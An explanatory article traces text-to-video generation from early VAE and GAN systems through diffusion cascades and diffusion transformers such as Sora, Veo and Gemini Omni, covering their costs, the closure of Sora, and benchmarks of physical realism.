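# Text-to-video generation from Make-A-Video to Sora and Veo

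## What is text-to-video generation, and how did the first systems work?

In text-to-video generation, a machine-learning model produces a video clip from a written description. A user types a prompt, such as "a hand lifts a cup", and the model returns a sequence of frames that should show that event when played in order. The model computes the colour of every pixel in every frame from statistical patterns learned from a large collection of images and videos, rather than retrieving existing footage. In 2016 researchers could do this for handwritten digits sliding across a small square. By the end of 2022 Meta and Google had systems that produced a few seconds of almost any scene a user described, and the first commercial products followed in 2023.

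Video is much harder to generate than still images, partly because there is less training data. In *Phenaki*, Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues (2022) contrasted image collections holding billions of captioned pictures with WebVid, a video collection of about 10 million clips. The output is also larger. A 1024×1024 still has about a million pixels, while a five-second clip from one 2022 system had 126 million. The frames must also be consistent with one another. A dog whose markings change from frame to frame looks wrong even if each frame would pass as a photograph. Finally, a single short prompt leaves most of a video unspecified, since it rarely describes what happens after the first few seconds.

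### The first systems, 2016 to 2018

In *Sync-DRAW*, Mittal, Marwah and Balasubramanian (2016) described what they believed was the first system to generate video from captions. It was a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses each training video into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the video from that list. To make a new video, the system draws the numbers at random and runs only the second network, with the caption as an extra input. The training clips were ten frames long and showed a digit moving either up and down or left and right, so there were only twenty possible captions. For each digit, the researchers left one of the two motions out of training, and the model still generated that motion when given the matching caption. They also trained it on footage of people walking and running. Viewers rated the generated clips of people 9.1 out of 10 on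 average, with 10 representing real footage, probably because such simple scenes left little room for error.

Other groups used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into a clip, and a discriminator, which classifies clips as real or generated; each trains against the other. *To Create What You Tell* (Pan, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) used three discriminators, one for the whole clip, one for single frames and one for the change between neighbouring frames. It also gave the discriminators real clips with the wrong captions, so that the generator could not succeed by producing realistic clips that didn't match the text. The data were videos of moving digits and a set of 518 cooking videos, and the output was 16 frames of 48×48 pixels. With only the whole-clip discriminator, the frames were blurry. Adding the single-frame discriminator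 sharpened them, but the digits sometimes changed shape as they moved. The third discriminator reduced this problem.

Li, Min and colleagues (2017), in *Video Generation From Text*, generated video in two steps. A VAE first drew a blurry still of the background and layout, which they called the gist, and a GAN then added motion. Their dataset had about 400 videos for each of ten sports, and their generated clips had 32 frames of 64×64 pixels. To evaluate the clips, they trained a classifier to recognise six of the sports. It labelled 78.1% of real clips correctly and 42.6% of generated ones. A version that went straight from text to video scored 10.1%, which is worse than guessing. When asked for kitesurfing on grass, the full system made the background green but could not produce convincing motion.

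### Diffusion

The systems of 2022 covered a far wider range of subjects, and most of them relied on diffusion, a method that had already transformed image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real video x, treated as a long list of pixel values, and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

The variable t runs from 0 to 1. As it rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, until at t = 1 almost nothing but noise remains. Suppose that α_t is 0.8 and σ_t is 0.6. A pixel of value 0.5 that draws a noise value of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network receives the noisy video and the noise level, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error of that estimate over random choices of noise and of t:

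L(x) = E ‖ε̂(z_t) − ε‖²

Anyone who knows the noise can recover the video, since x = (z_t − σ_t ε) / α_t. In the example, (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 gives back 0.5. To generate a video, the system starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate of the noise to form a rough guess at a clean video, moves a small step towards that guess, and repeats, often a hundred times or more.

*Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses this formulation, although in practice its networks predict a blend of noise and video, α_t ε − σ_t x, because predicting the noise alone made colours shift between frames at high resolution. A separate language network turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that the video networks take as input. At each step, the sampler can compute predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between them. This technique, called classifier-free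 guidance, makes results match the text more closely but vary less.

In most diffusion systems of 2022 and 2023, the denoising network was a U-Net, which processes an image at several scales, with shortcuts between layers of the same resolution. Sora and its successors replaced it with a transformer. A U-Net combines convolutions, which mix each point with its immediate neighbours, and attention, which lets each part of the input draw on every other part. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of parts. A clip of 16 frames at 64×64 has 65,536 positions, or about 4.3 billion pairs. If each position attends only to its own frame, and then separately to the same spot in the other frames, the number of pairs falls to about 270 million. Nearly all the early video models split attention in some version of this way.

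### Adding time to an image model

Meta's Make-A-Video, announced in September 2022, began as an image generator. Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a model could use captioned images to learn what the world looks like and how people describe it, and uncaptioned video to learn how it moves. They first trained networks to turn text into an image embedding, the embedding into a 64×64 image, and that image into larger versions.

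They then added layers that operate along the time axis, placing a temporal convolution after each spatial convolution and a temporal attention layer after each spatial attention layer. They set the starting weights so that the new layers passed their input through unchanged. Before further training, the extended network therefore worked exactly like the old one, and for each prompt it produced 16 pictures that matched the text but were unrelated to one another. Training on uncaptioned clips then adjusted the time layers to make the pictures consistent from one to the next, while preserving what the network had already learned about appearance.

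The result was 16 frames of 64×64 pixels. Another network added four frames between each neighbouring pair, for a total of 76, and two more networks enlarged the frames to 256×256 and then 768×768. Enlarging a frame requires inventing detail, and the video flickers if that detail differs from frame to frame. The first enlarging network therefore worked across time as well as space. Memory limits and a shortage of high-resolution video ruled this out for the second enlarging network, so Make-A-Video gave it the same starting noise for every frame instead. Make-A-Video then shrank the output to 512×512 because it looked cleaner.

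Researchers at the time relied on two automatic scores to compare systems. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, and FVD does the same for videos, including their motion. Lower is better for both. On MSR-VTT, a standard set of captioned videos, Make-A-Video reached an FID of 13.17, against 23.59 for CogVideo, an open research model from earlier in 2022. This was a large gain in picture quality, but FID ignores the order of frames, and the team computed it at 256×256, well below the size the system could produce. On a separate test set of human actions, Make-A-Video reached an FVD of 367.23, against 701.59 for CogVideo, so motion had improved as well.

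Singer and colleagues acknowledged a limitation of learning without video captions. A model whose training captions describe only still images cannot learn to connect words with differences visible only in motion, such as whether a hand is waving from left to right or from right to left.

### A cascade of seven models

Google's Imagen Video, from the same autumn, was a cascade, a chain in which one model makes a small, coarse video and others add frames and resolution. Its seven diffusion models had 11.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in total. The base model produced 16 frames of only 40×24 pixels. Three models then added frames and three enlarged them, until the clip had 128 frames of 1280×768 pixels and lasted 5.3 seconds at 24 frames a second. The final clip had more than 8,000 times as many pixels as the base model's output.

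Only the base model used attention over time, which can connect the first frame directly to the last. It needed such connections because it determined what happened throughout the clip, and its 40×24 resolution kept the computation manageable. The later models worked on far more pixels but had a smaller task, because their input already contained the motion. They used temporal convolutions, which link only nearby frames and need much less memory. In early experiments, Ho and colleagues found no significant gain from using attention in these later stages.

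The team could train the models in the cascade in parallel, provided that the later ones were trained on slightly noisy inputs so that they learned to tolerate flaws from the previous stage. Generating one batch of samples took 618 seconds, which the team cut to 35 by distillation. This meant repeatedly training a new model to do in one step what the old one did in two, until every model in the cascade needed only eight steps. The team also found that larger base models scored better, up to the 5.6 billion parameters they tried, and expected further gains from scale.

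### Video as a sequence of tokens

Phenaki, also from Google, did not use diffusion. It represented a video as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, somewhat like a language model represents text. Its tokenizer network cut the video into small blocks, turned each block into a list of numbers, and replaced that list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A matching decoder turned the tokens back into pixels.

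Earlier token-based systems encoded every frame separately, which wasted tokens because neighbouring frames are so alike. Phenaki's tokenizer encoded the first frame alone and the rest in blocks that spanned several frames. It needed 1,536 tokens for 11 frames, while the frame-by-frame methods needed 2,560 for ten. When Villegas and colleagues compared how well each method rebuilt real videos, the best frame-by-frame tokenizer produced slightly sharper single frames (an FID of 3.4 against Phenaki's 4.5) but considerably less accurate motion (an FVD of 166.6 against 65.8).

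The tokenizer also used information only from earlier frames, so a still image could count as a one-frame video, and a finished clip could be extended into a longer one.

Phenaki generated video with a transformer (a network built mainly from attention layers) that started with every token masked. It predicted all the tokens in parallel, kept some of the predictions, masked the rest again, and repeated this for 12 to 48 rounds, however long the clip. Predicting tokens one at a time would have taken one step per token. To continue a video, Phenaki encoded the last few frames, typically five, and generated what came next, under the same prompt or a new one. It could generate videos lasting minutes this way, although its training clips lasted 1.4 seconds. In one demonstration, a teddy bear swims in the ocean, dives, and turns into a panda when the prompt changes. Morphing one animal into the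 other was a weak way to follow the new prompt.

Like the two diffusion systems, Phenaki depended on still images for its breadth. Singer and colleagues, Ho and colleagues and Villegas and colleagues reported the following training data:

| System | Captioned images | Video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video | 2.3 billion, from a public collection | about 20 million, public, captions not used |
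| Imagen Video | 60 million internal, plus the public LAION-400M | 14 million internal, captioned |
| Phenaki | about 50 million, plus LAION-400M | about 15 million, captioned |

LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, contains violent and pornographic material. The Phenaki team knew this but used the dataset because it improved their results.

They also measured the effect of adding images to the training data. When they moved from video alone to an even mix of video and images, FVD worsened from 168.9 to 239.7, while FID on still images improved from 53.9 to 30.5. The model learned things from the images that its videos lacked, such as what a pencil drawing looks like, but it learned less about motion. With only 20% images, FID was already 29.4 and FVD had risen only to 198.4, and the main Phenaki model used that 80/20 split.

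### Latent diffusion and the first public product

None of these three systems was open to the public when Runway, a New York company that makes video-editing software, released its own. Runway had helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and it applied that system's central idea, latent diffusion, to video. In latent diffusion, an encoder first compresses each frame, the noising and denoising happen in the compressed form (the latent space), and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Make-A-Video and Imagen Video ran the diffusion process on the pixels themselves.

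*Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Esser, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) describes Gen-1, Runway's first video model. The model's encoder shrank each side of a frame eightfold and stored four numbers per position instead of three colour values, so the U-Net processed 48 times fewer numbers. This let a single model work at resolutions for which pixel-based systems needed a cascade. Like Make-A-Video, Gen-1 added time layers to an existing image model. It edited existing videos rather than creating scenes from nothing, using estimated depth maps to keep a video's shapes and movements while changing its appearance to fit a text or a picture.

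Gen-2 added generation from text alone. Runway announced it on 20 March 2023 and had it in web browsers and an iPhone app by 6 June (The Decoder, 2023). Between those dates, Runway offered limited access through the chat platform Discord. The company called it the first publicly available text-to-video product, according to Axios' *Runway brings AI movie-making to the masses* (2023). That claim is fair if "product" is read strictly, since anyone with the hardware and skill could already run CogVideo. Clips lasted up to four seconds, and Runway charged five cents per second. *Gen-2* (Germanidis, 2023) presented eight modes of use but, unlike the detailed papers of the year before, gave no architecture, size or training data.

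### How soon the 2022 systems fell behind

Meta's next model, Emu Video, presented at a conference in 2024, was simpler and better. *Factorizing Text-to-Video Generation by Explicit Image Conditioning*, by Girdhar, Singh and colleagues, describes how it generates a single image from the prompt and then animates that image, using latent diffusion for both steps. When the researchers held data and training effort constant, raters preferred the quality of this two-step version to that of direct generation in 70.5% of comparisons. The complete system had 6.0 billion parameters, compared with 9.6 billion for Make-A-Video and 11.6 billion for Imagen Video.

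The team showed people pairs of clips and asked which was better and why, with five raters per pair and the majority deciding. Emu Video won on quality in 96.8% of comparisons with Make-A-Video, 81.8% with Imagen Video, 78.5% with Gen-2 and 100% with CogVideo. The company was testing its own model, but the set-up did not obviously favour it. Imagen Video was closed, so the team had to use Google's published samples, which were presumably among its best, and they did not hand-pick Emu Video's clips. Emu Video beat Imagen Video on faithfulness to the prompt in only 56% of comparisons. Google's published prompts often asked for written words, which latent diffusion models of the period rendered badly.

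On the human-action test set, FVD, an automatic score, improved only modestly, from 367.2 for Make-A-Video to 317.1 for Emu Video. Raters who compared clips from the same test preferred Emu Video's quality 90.1% of the time. Girdhar and colleagues concluded that automatic scores did not reflect improvements in quality, and relied mainly on human judgement.

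## How do Sora, Veo and their successors work, and what do they cost?

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video from a single prompt. Clips from Runway's earlier Gen-2 had lasted four seconds. OpenAI's accompanying report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), describes Sora as a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model whose denoising network is a transformer instead of a U-Net. Google's first Veo model followed in May 2024, and Google has described its Veo models in similar terms.

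OpenAI's report left out "model and implementation details", including how many parameters Sora had, how much video it trained on and how much computation the training took. In October 2024, *Movie Gen* (Movie Gen team at Meta, 2024) described a 30-billion-parameter model in much more detail. Its figures can fill in OpenAI's outline, although Sora's and Veo's settings may well be different.

### How a diffusion transformer makes a video

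A diffusion transformer works on compressed video. Gen-1 compressed each frame separately, while newer encoders also compress along the time axis. Movie Gen's encoder shrinks a video's height, width and duration eightfold each, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. Those 16 numbers replace the 1,536 colour values of 512 pixels, a 96-fold reduction, compared with 48-fold in Gen-1. Because the encoder merges neighbouring frames, Movie Gen can generate a whole clip at its full frame rate, without the extra models that earlier systems needed to fill in missing frames. An early version of the encoder produced a few extreme values that showed up as spots in the video, so the team added a penalty for such values during training.

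The model then cuts the latent video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each serve as one token for the transformer. In Movie Gen, a patch is two positions high, two wide and one latent frame deep, which corresponds to 16×16 pixels over eight frames of the finished video. The network adds numbers to each token that encode its vertical position, horizontal position and place in time. The team found that adding them at every layer, instead of only at the first, reduced morphing and distortion.

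The largest clip that Movie Gen's main model handles has 256 frames of 768×768 pixels and lasts 16 seconds at 16 frames a second. Compression leaves 32 latent frames of 96×96 positions, and cutting these into 2×2 patches gives 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens. Each token attends to every other, which makes about 5.4 billion pairs. If every pixel were a token, just 16 frames of 64×64 pixels would need a similar number. Compression and patching therefore let about the same amount of attention cover 2,304 times as many pixels, and the last frame of a clip can attend directly to the first.

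Computation still grows faster than clip length. A clip twice as long has 147,456 tokens and 21.7 billion pairs, so the computation for attention quadruples, while that for the network's other operations doubles. By a rough count from Movie Gen's published dimensions, attention accounts for about 60% of the computation for the 16-second clip, so doubling the length would roughly triple the total.

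To generate a clip, the model fills every patch with random noise and cleans all of them together. Movie Gen uses flow matching, a close relative of the noise prediction in Imagen Video. During training, a program mixes a real latent video X₁ with noise X₀, and the network learns to predict the difference between them, called the velocity:

X_t = t X₁ + (1 − t) X₀

V = X₁ − X₀

Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean video, the opposite direction to Imagen Video's formula. (Meta's version has a constant of 0.00001, which makes almost no difference.) Suppose one latent value is 0.5 and its noise is −1. At t = 0.4 the mixture is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the velocity is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.6 gives −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5, the original value. OpenAI wrote that Sora learns to predict the clean patches. Anyone who knows the mixture and t can convert either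 prediction into the other, so the two methods differ less than they might seem to.

The prompt affects every step of this process. In each transformer block, the video tokens attend to an embedding of the text. Movie Gen builds this embedding from three language networks, one of which works letter by letter and encodes only the words that the user wants written in the video.

Meta's team found that the layout and motion of a video take shape in the first few denoising steps. They therefore kept the first 25 steps of a 250-step schedule and replaced the other 225 with 25 increasingly large ones, which gave nearly the same quality in 50 steps. A decoder then turns the latents into pixels. Because a whole clip would not fit in memory, it works on 32 frames at a time and blends the overlaps. Movie Gen also keeps one part of the 2022 cascade design, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that enlarges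 the result to 1080p.

### Flexible shapes and machine-written captions

Earlier developers usually cropped and trimmed their training videos to one standard size. A transformer takes a sequence of any length up to its limit, so a wider or longer video becomes more tokens. The developer sets the shape of a generated video by arranging the noisy patches in a grid of the right size. Sora could make widescreen video at 1920×1080, vertical video at 1080×1920 and anything in between. A grid one frame deep produces a still image, so the same network can learn from pictures and videos together.

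OpenAI also trained a version of Sora on square crops. Its videos sometimes showed the subject only partly in view, while the version trained on uncropped videos framed its subjects better. OpenAI supported this comparison with example clips but gave no scores. Meta's team also trained on clips of varying shape and length, but sorted them into five shapes and five ranges of duration so that all the clips in a training batch had the same number of tokens.

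Captions were another weak point of the early systems, and Make-A-Video had trained on video without any. OpenAI trained a model to write highly descriptive captions, used it on every video in the training set, and reported that the generated videos then matched their prompts better and looked better overall. Meta used two versions of a Llama model to write captions averaging 100 words. A separate classifier recognised 16 kinds of camera movement, and its labels were added to the start of the captions so that users can ask Movie Gen for a pan or a zoom. Google used several of its Gemini models to caption clips for Veo 3 at different levels of detail, according to the *Veo 3 Model Card*.

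A model trained on 100-word captions is poorly prepared for typical prompts, because most users type fewer than ten words. OpenAI and Meta both used a language model to expand the user's prompt before passing it to the video model, so many details of the finished clip come from the language model, not the user. But Meta's team observed that very elaborate descriptions of motion introduced visual flaws.

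### What training takes

Movie Gen trained on about 100 million video clips and a billion images, roughly seven times the clips and twice the images that Imagen Video used. The team started from a pool of videos between four seconds and two minutes long. They removed those with low resolution, too much on-screen text, little motion or a shaky camera, along with slideshows and near-duplicates, and cut the rest into single-shot clips of 4 to 16 seconds. Training then moved from cheap material to expensive material:

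| Stage | Frame size | Samples processed | Nvidia H100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 1,536 |
| Images and video | 256 pixels | 394.8 million | 3,072, then 6,144 |
| Images and video | 768 pixels | 73.8 million | 6,144, then 4,096 |

The last stage processed less than a fifth as many samples as the one before it but took most of the computation, because a clip at the larger size has nine times as many tokens. At their rated 700 watts each, 6,144 of these processors draw 4.3 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. The team then fine-tuned several copies of the model on a small set of videos and averaged the copies into one final model. People had selected the videos for lighting, colour and motion, and corrected their captions.

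Meta's team described their video pool by length and subject, without naming its sources. The companies that sold video generation disclosed less. OpenAI said that Sora had learned from publicly available and licensed videos, but not how many or exactly which ones. Google's *Veo*, a report on Veo 2, describes an autoencoder and a transformer-based denoising network. The Veo 3 model card lists the training data as "audio, video, and image data". Google DeepMind (2026) released Veo 3.1 Lite in April 2026 with a model card that refers readers to the Veo 3 card for both design and data. By contrast, Google's researchers had published the number of parameters in Imagen Video, and the number of clips and images used to train it, in 2022.

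Outsiders can examine models with open weights more closely because anyone can download and run them. According to the online guide *Foundation Model Engineering*, one such model, Alibaba's Wan 2.1, follows Sora's approach of running a diffusion transformer on spacetime patches.

### From Veo to Gemini Omni

When Google announced Veo in May 2024, it said the model could make 1080p videos more than a minute long. Veo 2 followed in December 2024 with resolutions up to 4K, and Google added it to the Gemini app, its AI assistant, in April 2025.

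Veo 3, released in May 2025, added sound, including dialogue and effects. *Veo*, Google's report on the third version, describes compressing audio and video into separate latents and removing noise from both jointly. Each can then influence the other during generation, so a footstep and its sound can occur at the same time. Meta instead generated a silent clip first, then used a separate audio model of 13 billion parameters to add a soundtrack.

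In May 2026 Google launched Gemini Omni, which replaced Veo in the Gemini app. Users can give it any mixture of text, images, video and audio, and then change the result through conversation. Mixed inputs help when something is hard to describe in words. In one example from Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the user supplies footage of a swimming whale and a picture of a reflective liquid, and asks for the liquid to move like the whale.

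Omni lets users correct a clip through conversation. With a model that accepts only text, a user who dislikes one detail must rewrite the prompt and generate a new clip, which may differ in every other respect. Omni takes the existing clip as input along with the new instruction, so each request builds on the last. In one of Google's examples, the user moves a violinist to another setting and then switches to an over-the-shoulder shot. Gen-1 already edited video from text instructions in 2023, and OpenAI demonstrated this with Sora. Omni combines editing and generation in one product. Google's examples show this working, but the company selected them itself and published no benchmark results at launch.

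At launch, Gemini Omni Flash accepted only voices as reference audio, and Google held back speech editing in existing videos while it studied how to offer this responsibly. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes the first Omni model as a transformer that accepts text, images, video and audio. The card's architecture entry does not mention diffusion, which Google had named in its reports on both Veo 2 and Veo 3, so it is unclear whether Omni still generates video that way.

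In May 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, according to handyai's *Model drop Gemini Omni*.

### Why clips are still short

Both Sora and Veo began with announcements of minute-long videos, but the products had much shorter limits. Veo users got up to eight seconds per clip. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora 2 allowed 10 seconds for free users of the app, 15 for subscribers paying $20 a month, and 25 for those paying $200, who also had access to a more advanced version of the model. Omni started at 10 seconds. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced an update on 5 November 2026 that raised the limit to 15 seconds and cut the price by 30%.

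Google said it chose Omni's original limit to make the tool easier to offer to many people, and not because of a technical constraint (as reported in eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*). The company's pricing makes this plausible. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory's summary of Google's documentation, lists one second of 720p video at 5,792 tokens and a million tokens at $12. At that rate, video costs about 7 cents a second, or $1.04 for a 15-second clip. The price rises to about 10 cents a second at 1080p and 21 cents at 4K. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, which documents the earlier version for developers, gives a maximum output of 57,920 tokens, exactly ten seconds at the same number of tokens per second.

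These are prices, and Google's own costs could be higher or lower. Google had not disclosed the cost or computation behind a clip when Omni launched, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. Gen-2 cost five cents a second in 2023, so users now pay slightly more per second for a far more capable model.

The models themselves also limit how long a video can be. At Movie Gen's settings, a one-minute video would have 276,480 tokens and 14 times as many attention pairs as a 16-second one. Developers can avoid this extra computation by generating a video in pieces, each continuing from the last few frames of the one before, as Phenaki did in 2022. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025) notes that such a method can continue indefinitely but suffers from limited memory and drift. If a character leaves the room and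 returns after the earlier frames have dropped out of the model's input, the model has nothing to match the character's face against. Small errors also build up because each piece inherits them from the previous one. Omni 1.2 Flash can extend a clip by 3 to 10 seconds at a time, up to a total of 30 seconds.

OpenAI's one-minute samples showed that Sora could produce a good video of that length, but not how often it did. The company listed incoherence in long videos among the model's common failures. A firm that charges for each clip, or gives clips away, has to consider how often the model fails as well as how good its best videos are. In that sense, the product's limit on video length partly reflects the limits of the model.

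### The end of Sora

OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT users in the United States and Canada on 9 December 2024, ten months after the preview. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, along with a social app for sharing generated clips. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and the API, which let other companies' software use the model, closed on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

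The best-known figure about the closure comes from the Wall Street Journal. Kotaku's *OpenAI's Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day* quotes the newspaper as saying that Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day", according to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. A loss is cost minus revenue, so if the source was right, running Sora cost more than the million dollars a day that several outlets gave as its cost. The Journal also reported that daily users peaked at about a million and fell below 500,000. If the loss stayed the same with half the users, it came to at least $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of the cheaper subscription.

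An OpenAI spokesperson explained the shutdown to The Verge by citing the company's need to focus and growing demand for computing power. The statement, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, did not mention losses or falling use.

Journalists have offered several explanations for OpenAI's decision to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using significant computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) interpreted the closure as part of a move from consumer products to business customers before a possible stock market listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which draws on the Journal, also cites copyright disputes, worry inside OpenAI about damage to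 its brand, and competition from Anthropic. It reports that OpenAI cancelled training runs for new video models.

The shortage of computing power is the best supported of these reasons, since OpenAI mentioned it too. It is also plausible because generating even a short clip requires dozens of passes over tens of thousands of tokens. The other explanations may be correct, but they rest on unnamed sources or journalists' interpretation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the research behind Sora would continue, with the team working on "world simulation research to advance robotics".

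## Do video models simulate the physical world?

In its 2024 report on Sora, OpenAI wrote that scaling video models is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". This prediction about later models is more cautious than the report's title, which already calls video models "world simulators".

OpenAI offered four kinds of example. When Sora's virtual camera moved, people and objects kept consistent positions in three-dimensional space. People and animals often, though not always, persisted while hidden or out of frame. Some actions had lasting effects, so a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas and a man's bite marks stayed in his burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora rendered the game's world and moved the player around in it. OpenAI had not built rules about objects or space into the model, and attributed these abilities purely to scale.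 It also acknowledged that Sora did not model breaking glass accurately, that food did not always change when someone ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The evidence for both the abilities and the failures consisted of sample clips, without measurements.

The word "simulator" can refer to at least three abilities. A model may produce plausible video, so that a viewer who watches a glass fall notices nothing wrong. It may predict correctly in new situations, such as a glass falling on the Moon. Or it may respond correctly to actions, so that the glass slides further if someone pushes it harder. OpenAI's examples mostly show the first ability. Even in the Minecraft clips, Sora generated the player's moves, so the clips could not show how it would respond to anyone else's.

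### Why watching video might teach physics

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides of whether video models learn physics. Supporters say that a model cannot predict the next frame of a video unless it has learned how objects move, that things fall down, not up, and how juice changes the colour of water. Language models learned grammar just by predicting text, so video models might learn physics in a similar way.

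Sceptics reply that a model can produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns from its training data. They add that such a model learns only from observation, so it has great difficulty telling causes from coincidences, whereas a child can push a toy and see what happens.

The supporters' argument also fits diffusion models imperfectly, because these models learn to remove noise from a whole clip at once instead of predicting one frame after another. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out a further complication with text prompts: an apple in a generated video may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene, or simply because the prompt specified it. A useful test therefore needs situations where physical laws and familiar patterns lead to different results.

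### Familiar and unfamiliar motion

Companies rarely disclose their training videos in detail, so outsiders can seldom be sure that a situation is new to a commercial model. In a 2024 experiment, researchers avoided this problem by training diffusion transformers from scratch on simulated videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. The models had 22 to 310 million parameters and trained on 30,000 to 3 million videos. The researchers then gave each model the first three frames of a new video, had it generate the rest, and measured how far the balls' speeds were from the correct ones.

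For the ball at constant speed, the largest model with the most data had an average error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This is nearly perfect, since the measuring method itself had an error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

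The models' mistakes looked like copying from the training data. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse course, probably because the closest training example was moving the other way. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

Scale helped the models recombine familiar objects. In a more complex simulation, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. When a model had trained on six combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of unseen combinations to be physically abnormal, compared with 10% when it had trained on 60. The models also handled unseen collision speeds well if the training data included both slower and faster collisions.

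Movie Gen has about 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the bouncing-ball tests, and it trained on real footage. Even so, the test results suggest a limited version of OpenAI's claim. A model trained on enough varied data may rarely have to generate scenes far outside that data, so it could be a useful simulator, but its accuracy in ordinary scenes is weak evidence of its accuracy in truly unfamiliar ones.

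### Filmed experiments and human judges

Motamed and colleagues tested models that had learned from real video. For their Physics-IQ benchmark, they filmed 66 physical experiments from three angles. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes on one side of it should fall. Each model received either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame, and generated the next five seconds. Most models also received a description that did not give away the outcome. The score measures whether motion occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount, and how closely the pixels match. The team filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 means that generated videos match real ones as closely as two real takes match each other.

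The best of eight systems on the physics test, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, the lowest of all, although its videos looked the most realistic. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to pick out the generated video from a pair of one real and one generated, was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing. Realism and physical accuracy had no significant correlation across the eight systems, though eight are too few to rule out a moderate one.

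Sora scored low partly because it often cut to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which the scoring penalises heavily. A clip from Runway's Gen-3 is clearer evidence of a physical error. A burning match was supposed to go into a glass of water, but as the flame touched the water, a candle appeared and the match lit it. Each frame looked good. Matches often light candles in videos, so this is the kind of mistake the sceptics would expect.

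*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used human judgement, which does not require a generated video to match one particular recording. Its prompts cover 197 actions, mostly sports. Three people rated each video from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt and, separately, for physical common sense. People rating the physics did not see the prompt. A video passed if it scored at least 4 on both.

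Alibaba's Wan 2.1 did best, passing 32.6% of the time overall and 21.9% of the time on a set of especially hard actions. Because a video could fail by ignoring the prompt, these figures understate how often the physics alone was acceptable. Sora passed 23.3% of the time, but it was tested on only 60 videos, too few to tell whether it was better or worse than Wan. The raters most often saw violations of the conservation of mass and momentum, in about 40% of the cases where those laws applied. The videos got reflection and buoyancy wrong less than 20% of the time. Physical common sense had almost no correlation with how attractive a video was (0.09) or how much motion it contained (0.002).

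The first Sora and Wan 2.1 have since had successors, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### What Veo 3 did without task training

The supporters' best evidence came from Google DeepMind in September 2025, in work that two of the Physics-IQ researchers helped lead. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved a task that the model had not been specifically trained for. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured more systematically.

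In the maze task, a red circle had to slide along white paths to a green circle without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes at least once in ten attempts. Veo 2, announced by Google five months earlier, solved 14%. In another task, the model had to pick out the animals in a picture and line them up. Veo 3 produced the right number of animals up to 93% of the time within ten attempts, while Veo 2 was close to chance.

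If all the mazes were equally hard, a model could solve 78% of them within ten attempts by succeeding on only 14% of attempts. The real rate was probably higher, because some mazes are easier than others. Wiedemer and colleagues found that success generally rose substantially between one attempt and ten, with no sign of levelling off. They saw this as room for improvement, since a program could generate many videos and pick the correct one. That works for a maze, where software can check the path, but it is much less helpful for predicting a physical event, where the user does not already know the right answer.

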